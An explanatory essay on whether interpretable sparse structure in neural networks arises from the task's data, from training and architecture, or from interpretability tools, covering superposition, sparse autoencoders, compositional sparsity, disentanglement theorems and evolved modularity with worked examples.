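# Is interpretable sparsity a property of the task or of the trained network?

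## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which number in the millions or billions in a large network, until the outputs fit a set of examples. There is no obvious reason why a person should be able to understand the trained network, and often they can't, but researchers keep finding parts they can interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Another is a direction in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) that tracks gender, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen".

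Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies such parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's main method as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into components, proposing what each one does, and testing the proposal. If this succeeds and a trained network does break into a few nameable parts, we can then ask what put them there.

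The parts in a description of a network may come from the task's data. Every dataset has a generative structure, meaning the hidden variables and rules that produced it and the way they combine, and a network that predicts the data well may have to recover some of that structure. The parts may also come from the training procedure and the architecture, which may favour simple solutions where a different procedure would have produced a more tangled solution to the same task. Or they may come from the interpretability method, since most methods are designed to favour short descriptions and might return one whatever they are applied to. If the parts come from the task, a description of one network should also apply to the next network trained on that task. If they come from training, engineers can try to train for more of them. If they come from the method, the description partly reflects how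 the method works.

### Three kinds of sparsity

Sparse means mostly zero, and writers on neural networks apply the word to different things. *Input sparsity* means the output depends on few of the input variables, or on few combinations of them. *Activation sparsity* means only a few units are active on any one input, though different units may be active on the next. *Weight sparsity* means most connection weights are exactly zero.

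None of these implies another. Take a network with 100 inputs, 100 units in a single hidden layer, and one output.

- Let the output equal the first input and ignore the other 99. Each hidden unit can still hold its own mixture of all 100 inputs, with output weights that make everything except the first input cancel. The function has as much input sparsity as it could have, yet every weight is nonzero and nearly every unit is active nearly all the time.
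- Let each hidden unit take a single input and square it, and let the output add up the squares. About 2 per cent of the connections are nonzero. The output depends on all 100 inputs, and every unit is active unless its own input happens to be zero.
- Let each hidden unit compare the whole input with a stored template and output zero unless the match is close. Few units are active at once, but every unit connects to every input, and any input can tip the result.

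Engineers treat activation sparsity and weight sparsity as separate ways to reduce computation. If a fraction λₐ of the units is active and a fraction λ_w of the weights is nonzero, a computation that skips the zeros needs only λₐ·λ_w of the original operations (*Activity Sparsity Complements Weight Sparsity for Efficient RNN Inference*, 2023). If both fractions are one tenth, it needs one hundredth of the operations. Some large language models have only activation sparsity. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, so most of its units are inactive, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) class it as weight-dense in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* because almost all its weights are nonzero. In their own sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

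### Legible and decomposable

Sparsity is a count, and a low count does not guarantee that anyone can interpret the result. A part is *legible* if a person can say what it responds to or does, and that description predicts its behaviour on new inputs. Without the second condition, any plausible description would pass. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes one automated test. A language model writes a description of a unit, the testers simulate the unit's activations from the description alone, and the score is the agreement between simulated and real activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defends this kind of scoring over comparison with a "correct" description, on the grounds that many units have no single correct description in words.

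A network is *decomposable* if people can split it into parts that they can study and alter separately. The parts don't have to be sparse or legible. For example, two dense, unreadable networks that run side by side and have their outputs added at the end form a decomposable network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) instead uses "decomposability" to mean that each part has an intuitive explanation, which is closer to legibility. Lipton also doubted that simple kinds of model, such as rule lists and decision trees, stay readable however large they get, since a large enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

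A part can also do a distinct and useful job that nobody has a word for. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and might rely on a chemical pattern that chemists have not yet noticed.

### One function, two layers

A very small network is enough to show that what a network computes does not settle what its parts look like. Let x₁ measure how strongly a picture suggests a cat, and x₂ how strongly it suggests a car. A linear layer of two units copies them:

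h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees (and flip the sign of one, which only makes the arithmetic tidier):

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The next layer can undo the rotation, because (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = x₁ and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = x₂. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the copying layer holds 3 and 1 and the rotated layer holds about 2.83 and 1.41, but after the next layer both networks have 3 and 1. The two networks give the same output for every input.

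Only the copying layer, whose units represent "cat" and "car", is interpretable. The rotated layer's units represent "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which Elhage and colleagues cite as examples of what look like mixtures of features. The copying layer uses two of its four possible connections, while the rotated layer uses all four. If pictures seldom show a cat and a car together, activation sparsity also differs, because a cat alone activates one unit in the copying layer and both in the rotated layer. The data, the task and the input-output behaviour are the same for both layers.

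Which layer counts as mixed depends on what x₁ and x₂ measure. If they were the loudness of a sound at the left and right ears, their sum would be roughly the overall loudness and their difference a clue to the sound's direction, so the rotated layer could reasonably be called the interpretable one.

Any invertible matrix M works in place of the 45-degree rotation, provided that the next layer applies its inverse. But in most networks, a layer usually applies a nonlinear activation function to each unit separately after the weighted sum. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which removes most of the freedom to choose M. If a ReLU follows the rotated layer, the input x = (1, 2) gives sums of 2.12 and −0.71, which the ReLU turns into 2.12 and 0. The input (1.5, 1.5) also gives 2.12 and 0, so the later layers produce the same output for both inputs.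 If the ReLU follows the copying layer instead, the two inputs stay distinct.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of axes in a layer the next layer can undo. In a linear layer these include any invertible change, but in a ReLU layer they include only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input doubles its output, which the next layer can halve. They then transformed one layer of a small trained image network, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

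An activation function therefore gives the individual units a special status, which Elhage and colleagues call a *privileged basis*. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating the representation in an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier lowers the share of units that people can interpret, but the same rotation does not lower it in a version without an activation function at that point. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks whose activation function acts along directions other than those of the individual units. After training, the representations lined up with those directions, so the architecture determined the directions of the structure in these networks.

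Some freedom to change a network's internals without changing its output remains in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, and no activation function acts on that total unit by unit. Spare units also bring some freedom back, even with ReLUs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that one can duplicate units, rescale them, and add units whose effects cancel or go unused, all without changing the output on any input. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have nearly uncorrelated internal geometry, meaning that which inputs one network represents as similar is nearly unrelated to which inputs the other does.

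### Features, dictionaries and circuits

Because a single unit may represent a mixture of properties, researchers usually look for directions instead. A *feature* is a direction or small subspace of a network's activations that represents one property of the input. The rotated layer still has a cat feature, the direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the activations move as x₁ grows.

A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When they were absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference. In a regular pentagon, a feature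 that is present also registers at about 0.31 of its strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction. This is tolerable if features seldom occur together, and a ReLU with a suitable threshold can filter it out. That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that units that respond to several unrelated things, the usual evidence for superposition, can arise without it.

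A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train to find feature directions. It rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary d₁, d₂, …, dₘ:

h ≈ ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with most of the zᵢ equal to zero

The SAE computes the coefficients from h with one layer of its own, and training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

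The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary vectors, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors to match.

On the rotated layer, a picture with a cat and no car, with x₁ = 3, gives h = (2.12, 2.12). The coefficients add up to 4.24 along the two unit axes, but only 3 along the cat direction. The penalty therefore favours the cat and car directions, and an SAE can recover them despite the rotation because cats and cars seldom share a picture. If x₁ and x₂ were instead independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, every pair of perpendicular axes would have the same average penalty, but a penalised search over such pairs would still return one of them.

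A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. One way to find a circuit is to prune the network. Gao and colleagues pick a narrow task, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They delete units by freezing each at its average activation, and search for the smallest set that still does the task well enough. They then delete only that set to check whether the network loses the ability. This search also favours small circuits, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

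An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the original network does, and reproducing the network's output is not enough to show that. For example, an account that includes the claim "Unit 1 holds the cat signal" reproduces every output of the rotated network, but the claim is false of that network.

### Three comparisons

Finding a sparse, interpretable description of one network doesn't show where the sparsity comes from, because all three views predict such a description. To distinguish between the views, researchers have to vary one factor while holding the others fixed.

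| What changes | If the structure comes from the task | If it comes from training and architecture | If it comes from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data, with the same training and tool | The parts change to match the new data, and vanish if it has no sparse structure | The parts stay about as few and as tidy | The description stays about as sparse and legible |
| The training or architecture, with the same task and tool | The same parts recur | The parts differ from one procedure to another | The description stays about as sparse and legible, even for an untrained network |
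| The tool, with the same data and trained network | Different tools agree on the parts | Different tools agree on the parts | The parts change with the tool, and a partly random tool does nearly as well |

Each view can be partly right. In the cat and car example, the two signals rarely occurred together in the data, an activation function would have tied them to single units, and the penalty picked out their directions.

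*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows one way to test an interpretability method by changing the training data. Saliency maps are meant to show which regions of an image drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set, trained the same architecture until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and drew the maps again. Some still looked plausible. A plain edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced similar pictures. Shuffling the labels leaves the structure of the images intact, so a full test for sparse parts must also change the generative structure of the data.

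Theiss and colleagues kept the task fixed and trained small networks from different random starts. The task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training produced six distinct two-unit ReLU networks, which fall into two families with nearly uncorrelated geometry. The families agree on the task but compute different functions, so the task did not determine the networks' parts, even though the networks had no spare units. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, among networks that compute the same function, selecting the smallest weights can leave a single geometry under certain conditions. When parts recur across training runs, a shared bias in the training procedure may therefore be part of the reason. A fair comparison must also count two parts as the same if they differ only in order or scale.

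Comparisons that change the tool are the hardest to interpret. Two tools may disagree because one of them is wrong, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that large networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well. A *random baseline* helps by showing what the same analysis finds when the network or the tool has random parameters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with frozen random parts came within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones on one test of how well a few dictionary entries pick out a known concept. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs often score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. A result like that counts against training as the source of the sparsity, but it does not show that the tool is at fault. Text may already be sparse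 before any network processes it, and a random network may preserve that structure. Finding out whether the sparsity comes from the tool or the text requires changing the data as well.

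## The view that sparse structure comes from the task

The oldest version of this view comes from Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) argued that complex systems are usually hierarchies. For example, cells make up tissues, which make up organs, and words make up sentences, which make up paragraphs. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly between them.

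His example is a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the temperature is even throughout the building. In the short run, the temperatures in each room change almost independently of the other rooms. A room affects the others in the long run only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to track these slower changes.

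Simon thought that such systems make up a tiny share of all imaginable systems, but he expected them to be common anyway, and he used the example of two watchmakers to explain why. Both build watches of 1,000 parts. The first adds parts one at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch. If the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon concluded that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

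If Simon was right that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, a model of the world can ignore nearly all possible interactions and still predict well. But he also raised a doubt that favours the opposing view, that the structure comes from the tool. Systems without a hierarchy might exist but escape our understanding, so the world may look hierarchic because we notice only its hierarchic parts. He thought the evolutionary argument was at least half the truth and left the rest open. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that nonlinear causation is a problem for near-decomposability, presumably because a weak link can then have a large effect.

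### Why physical data might be easy to model

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) applied similar reasoning to neural networks. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. An arbitrary function that gives the probability of a cat for each image would take that many numbers to specify, yet networks with a few million weights recognise cats well. The functions people want networks to learn must therefore be a tiny and unusual fraction of all functions.

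Lin and colleagues trace this to physics. They write the negative logarithm of the data's probability, a measure of how surprising the data are, as a polynomial in the measured values. In physics these polynomials usually have a degree of only 2 to 4. *Locality*, the principle that things directly affect only their surroundings, sets most of the coefficients to zero. *Symmetry* makes many of the others equal, because the same law holds everywhere. A general polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 successive air pressure readings from a microphone has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, a few thousand remain, and if the law is also the same at every moment, three are enough.

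Physical data also come from a sequence of steps. In a simplified example from Lin and colleagues, a choice between cat and dog sets the likely colouring and posture, these determine an image, and the last steps add a position and a background. They proved that if each step depends only on the one before, an ideal classifier can undo the steps in reverse order, one at a time, without losing any information beyond what the random steps had already destroyed. This is the most direct argument from generative structure to structure inside a network, because the classifier's intermediate results correspond to the hidden variables of the data. By the same reasoning, a network trained on data with several independent hidden variables might keep them in separate subspaces (a *factored* representation). But the theorem shows only that a classifier can work this way, and another classifier could reach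 the same answers through different intermediate results.

Symmetry seems to matter less than locality. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) cites a proof that building a symmetry into one class of learning methods can divide the number of examples they need by the number of transformations in the symmetry, but this reduction is usually far too small for high-dimensional data. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) compared symmetry and locality on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In a convolutional network, each unit reads a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights. The researchers trained one such network with shared weights and one without, and both clearly beat networks whose units read the whole layer below. Because the architecture supplied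 the locality, the result shows that matching an architecture to the task helps, but not that an unrestricted network would find the local structure.

Lin and colleagues acknowledged that a simple physical system can produce messy data if some of its variables go unrecorded or if the instruments record complicated functions of them. Even when the law behind the data is simple, they did not expect a trained network to reproduce it exactly, so the network's weights may be a poor guide to whether the law was simple.

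### Functions made of small functions

Poggio's group at MIT has developed a more general form of the argument that does not rely on physics. *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) presents it to mathematicians, and *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines the property it relies on. A function of d variables is *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from constituent functions that each take at most a small, constant number of inputs, and the number of constituents grows no faster than a polynomial in d (such as d² or d³).

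Without the limit on the number of constituents, every function of d bits would count as compositionally sparse, because two-input logic gates can compute any such function if enough of them are used. The limit excludes nearly all of the 2^(2^d) functions of d bits, because they need a number of gates that grows exponentially with d. Compositional sparsity also differs from input sparsity, weight sparsity and activation sparsity. A compositionally sparse function may depend on all of its inputs, and a network that computes it may have dense weights, because compositional sparsity is a property of the function.

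The central theorem is that every efficiently Turing-computable function is compositionally sparse. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and rewrites symbols on a tape, and "efficiently" means the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Danhofer and colleagues prove the theorem by turning the computation into a circuit.

1. Each step of the machine changes only a few symbols, so a run of T steps unrolls into a circuit of roughly T log T logic gates.
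2. Some gates may have many inputs. A tree of k − 1 two-input gates can replace a gate with k inputs, so that, for example, 11 small AND gates do the work of one AND gate with 12 inputs.
3. The new circuit is still of polynomial size, and each of its gates has two inputs, as the definition requires.

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) then replaces every gate with a small, fixed-size neural subnetwork. The resulting deep network has few connections and computes the function to any chosen precision.

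For smooth functions of real numbers there is also a formula for the size of the network:

N = O(s·ε^(−k/r))

N is the number of units, s is the number of constituent functions, k is the number of inputs each one takes, and ε is the largest error allowed. The smoothness r is the number of derivatives that exist and stay bounded. The O means the formula omits a constant factor. The total number of inputs affects N only through s.

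Suppose a function has 16 inputs and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, like a knockout tournament. That takes 15 two-input functions. With r = 2 and ε = 0.1, and with the constant set to 1,

15 × 0.1^(−2/2) = 15 × 10 = 150 units

If all we know is that the function is smooth, the formula for a network with one hidden layer has all 16 inputs in the exponent:

0.1^(−16/2) = 10^8 units

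Mathematicians call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the two figures to 1,500 and 10^16.

The omitted constant matters, partly because errors accumulate from layer to layer. The tree has four layers. If each layer can double the error in its input and adds its own error of size e, the final error can reach (8 + 4 + 2 + 1)e = 15e. To keep that below 0.1, each constituent's error must be at most 0.0067, which raises the estimate from 150 units to 2,250, still far below 10^8.

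This counts the units that a suitable network would need, but researchers train networks without a diagram of the function to copy. Poggio and colleagues point out that an exact copy isn't necessary, because any network whose connections include the function's graph can represent the function. They also give a reason why training might find shared constituents. If a thousand kinds of object have the same lower-level constituents and differ only in the last step, training on all of them at once pushes the network towards constituents that serve them all. In their estimate, this could reduce the gap between training error and test error by a factor of up to about 30, the square root of 1,000. The argument assumes that the shared constituents exist. If they do, it would help explain why image classifiers have units for widely useful features such as curves.

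### The hash-function objection

The theorem cannot explain why some networks are interpretable, because it covers so many functions, including some whose circuits people cannot interpret. One example is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a message into a short string of bits that looks random. Ordinary computers evaluate hashes quickly, so by the theorem a hash function is compositionally sparse. A person can describe what each gate in the circuit does to the outputs of the gates before it. But halfway through the circuit, by design, there is no useful description of what a gate's output means in terms of the message.

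The theorem also applies to neural networks themselves, because computers can run them efficiently. An untrained network with random weights therefore computes a compositionally sparse function, and so does a network that has memorised shuffled labels. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective: Sparse Compositionality and Efficiently Computable Intelligence*, accepts that any function an AI model computes must have a sparse form, "even if that structure is not explicit in the trained architecture." Since random networks also compute compositionally sparse functions, this property can't be what distinguishes networks with nameable parts.

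It is also unclear which sparse form a network would learn. A tree of two-input multiplications can compute the product of four numbers in 15 ways, depending on how the numbers are grouped. For 16 numbers there are about 6 × 10^15 such trees. They all give the same output and use 15 multiplications, so neither the task nor a preference for fewer parts determines which one a network would learn. Danhofer and colleagues list this choice among the open questions of the theory. The data may not determine it either, since an impossibility theorem shows that *disentanglement* (recovering the separate hidden variables) cannot be done from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

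Between its attention layers, a transformer has blocks of ordinary units called MLPs. In his 2026 article, Poggio predicts that, after suitably reordering the units of a trained MLP, engineers can remove most of its weights with little loss of accuracy, leaving each unit with a number of connections that does not grow with the network's width. He cites reports of language models that lose little performance when pruned by up to 99 per cent. The prediction is worth testing, but it goes further than the theorem, which guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function. No reordering of the units in the rotated cat-and-car layer would make any of its connections unnecessary, and a wide layer that rotates all its inputs together would be just as dense.

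### Learning one step at a time

Defenders of the view can answer that networks cannot learn a hash function from examples, which is why nobody finds one inside a trained network. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most cryptographers believe, then no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from its inputs and outputs. The tasks deep learning succeeds on must therefore have further structure that makes them learnable, and this structure might also produce nameable parts.

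*Staircase functions* are the best-studied candidate. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the output is the product of four of them, x₁x₂x₃x₄. Any three inputs together carry no information about the output, so a learner who doesn't know which four matter has to test whole groups of four, of which there are 3,921,225. Now add easier terms:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

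Here x₁ correlates with the output by itself, so a learner can find it by checking the 100 inputs one at a time. The product of x₁ and x₂ also correlates with the output, so once the learner has x₁, it can find x₂ with another 99 checks. Finding the third and fourth inputs the same way brings the total to 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 checks. The direction of gradient descent's weight updates also depends on such correlations, although gradient descent does not check inputs one at a time.

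Simon gave a similar example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to 500.

According to Danhofer and colleagues, Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent can learn staircase functions in polynomial time by combining simple features into more complex ones from layer to layer. A network that learns this way has to represent x₁x₂ before it can build x₁x₂x₃, so the order of learning gives it intermediate parts that match the steps of the task. This explains nameable parts better than compositional sparsity alone does, because it does not apply to hashes or random networks.

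The proof needed a specially designed network trained one layer at a time. Related results mostly cover networks of two or three layers, and how fast these networks learn can depend on details such as whether training reuses examples. The claim that real tasks resemble staircases is a conjecture. Danhofer and colleagues support it by noting that written text often includes intermediate steps, as in a worked solution, so a language model can learn each step from examples of that step. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, may help for the same reason.

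Research on artificial hierarchical data also supports this view. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) starts from the premise that learnable data must be highly structured, because learning a generic task would take exponentially many examples. It notes that trained deep networks form hierarchical representations, but that the link between these representations and the other properties of successful networks is unexplained. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) draw on physics to argue that networks organise information according to the multi-scale structure of natural data. But they expect the structures in a network to depend on its architecture and training as well as on the data, and to capture only part of the data's hierarchy.

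### Do separately trained models agree?

If structure comes from the task, models trained in different ways should end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that representations become more alike as models get better, even when the models differ in architecture, training data and objective, and even when one processes text and another images. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

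To compare a language model with an image model, researchers can give captions to one and the matching pictures to the other. The two models' activations have different dimensions, so they can't be compared directly. Instead, researchers can find each item's nearest neighbours within each model and count how many the two models share. Huh and colleagues found that better models agree more on this measure, but they found only a very weak trend on CKA, which compares all the distances at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) cites later work from 2026 in which the trend on CKA and some other measures disappeared after a correction for the models' width and depth. That later work suggests that models share local neighbourhoods but not the overall geometry.

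Bangachev and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple statistical model. They write the representation of an item X as

representation of X = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the item has, such as "animal" or "striped". Most entries are zero, and the list depends only on the item. M is how strongly a particular model weights each attribute (the symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), and A contains the directions that the model uses for the attributes. M and A depend on architecture and training. Two items that share many attributes are close together in any good model, but the exact distances vary with M and A. In this account, the task determines which attributes each item has, and training determines how the network stores them.

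To test the account, they trained sparse autoencoders on a variety of models and found that the sparse features typically agreed more across models than the original activations did. Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the vectors to equal length also increased agreement, as expected if some of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the data. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that models have noisier representations of what they have seen less often.

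The agreement between text and image models is the hardest evidence to explain without the task, because a caption and the pixels of a picture have almost nothing in common except what they depict. Agreement between models within one modality is less informative, because they often share training data and methods, and similar inputs may produce similar activations even in untrained networks. The sparse autoencoder result has a further weakness, because sparse autoencoders can also score well on random transformers. Measuring the agreement between untrained networks would show how much of it training produced.

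This kind of agreement is also weak evidence about whether a network has nameable parts. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so in the cat-and-car example every picture has the same neighbours in the copying layer as in the rotated layer. The two layers would score perfectly on any of these measures, although only one of them has a unit for cats.

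## The view that it comes from training and architecture

Training scores a network only on its outputs, plus any penalty its designers add. Two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs therefore get the same score before any penalty, even if they work differently inside. Which one training reaches must depend on something else, such as the architecture, the random starting weights, the rule for updating them, the penalty, or the order in which examples arrive. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, also argues that fitting the data puts little pressure on a network to develop mechanisms that people can edit one at a time.

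Much of this freedom, such as reordering the units, leaves the description unchanged. The argument matters only if networks with the same outputs also differ in ways that change the description, as the copying and rotated cat-and-car layers do. Even then, it shows only that one task could lead to different parts. Whether this happens in practice depends on which networks training tends to produce.

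### A theorem about unlabelled data

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the theorem that rules out disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose that a list z of two or more independent, continuous hidden variables, such as an object's size and brightness, generates a set of pictures. Then infinitely many functions f turn z into another list ẑ = f(z) such that

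- ẑ has exactly the same distribution as z,
- f is reversible, and
- a change in any one entry of z changes every entry of ẑ (with negligible exceptions).

If a rule g turns z into a picture, then the rule "undo f, then apply g" turns ẑ into the same picture. Both accounts predict the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method that receives only pictures can't determine which is right. Any representation that separates the entries of z mixes the entries of ẑ.

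The proof constructs f by rescaling each variable separately to follow a standard bell curve, rotating the result, and then undoing the rescaling. The rotation is undetectable because independent bell-curve variables of equal spread have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

For example, suppose size and brightness are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an object has size 0.8 and brightness 0.5. On the bell curve these become 0.84 and 0. The 45-degree turn from the cat-and-car example gives 0.60 and 0.60, and undoing the rescaling gives ẑ = (0.72, 0.72). If only the brightness changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, both entries of ẑ change, giving ẑ = (0.93, 0.38).

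The theorem allows a trained network to separate its variables without labels, but it implies that the distribution of the data can't be the whole reason when this happens. The method must also favour some solutions over others, and the favoured solutions must happen to match the variables that produced the data.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images whose true variables were known. They used six training methods, each at six strengths and from 50 random starts, and kept the architecture the same. Within a data set, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. These scores measure how well a network separates the variables. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without using the true variables.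 The data and architecture therefore did not determine how well these networks separated the variables.

### What labels and sparsity can recover

Most classifiers learn from labels, which the theorem leaves out. Identifiability theory studies when the available information determines the hidden variables. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves that ordinary training on class labels can recover these variables up to a linear transformation if they lie on a sphere and cluster around a centre for each class. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved a related result without the sphere assumption.

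The reason is fairly simple. Suppose that the true log-odds between any two classes (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are a weighted sum of the hidden variables. A classifier computes its own log-odds as a weighted sum of the activations h in its last hidden layer. If it predicts the probabilities perfectly, the two sums must agree for every pair of classes. With two hidden variables and two units, the equations might be

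h₁ + h₂ = 2z₁ and h₁ − h₂ = 2z₂

which give h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₁ − z₂. However complicated the process that turned z into pixels, the classifier has undone all of it except a linear mixture.

Real networks provide some evidence of this. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activations for the first two added up to roughly those for the third. The pattern held across ten such examples, but it did not hold when they added up pixels instead of activations.

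But apart from a factor of √2, the mixture in the equations is the rotated cat-and-car layer. Recovering the hidden variables up to a linear transformation therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether individual units correspond to individual variables. Such recovery also requires enough units. Zhou and Klindt proved that the best representation is generally not linear if a layer has fewer units than there are independent combinations of hidden variables that affect the labels. In simulations with eight such combinations, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones until the layer had eight units.

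Extra information can remove the remaining mixture. One source is how pictures change over time in a video, because the function f in Locatello's theorem preserves the distribution of single pictures but need not preserve the way they follow one another. If size changes quickly and brightness slowly, a mixture of the two changes at both speeds, which distinguishes it from either one alone. Sparsity can also help: if few hidden variables are active at once, a sparse dictionary method can separate them after training, though the network's own units stay mixed. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, the variables recovered this way had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when only one was active at a time, and a lower correlation when more were active.

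The units themselves can also line up with the variables, if activations cannot be negative and training favours low energy (the average squared activation). Take two sparse, non-negative variables, each with a mean and variance of 1. A unit that copies one of them has an energy of 2. A unit that holds (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but an energy of 3, while one that holds (z₁ − z₂)/√2 has an energy of 1. Together, these two mixtures have the same energy as two copies. But a non-negative layer can't hold the difference, which is often below zero, and every mixture it can hold has more energy than a copy with the same variance.

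Zhou and Klindt tested networks with and without a final ReLU on simulated data. All the networks recovered the variables behind the data up to a linear mixture, but only those with a ReLU and data from sparse, non-negative variables came close to one variable per unit. The units stayed mixed without the ReLU on the same data, and with the ReLU when the variables lay on a sphere.

The theorems assume that training finds the best possible solution and that a true list of hidden variables exists. For real images and text, nobody knows whether such a list exists, and Zhou and Klindt suggest the question may be philosophical.

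### Evolving modules

Biologists had a similar dispute earlier. Many biological networks are modular, like Simon's nearly decomposable systems, but simulated evolution tended to produce non-modular networks even for tasks that divide cleanly into separate parts.

In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small circuits of logic gates to compute goals such as (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w). When they kept this goal fixed, the evolved circuits were not modular. They then switched every few generations between this goal and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w), which combines the same two subtasks differently. The circuits now evolved a module for each XOR and needed only small changes to adapt to each switch. Switching between goals that did not share subtasks did not have this effect.

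Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson obtained modules without varying the goal. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, published in 2013, they evolved networks that had to report whether both halves of a tiny artificial retina contained certain patterns. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks. When they also penalized each connection, the networks that evolved were modular, often with separate modules for the left and right halves, and performed no worse.

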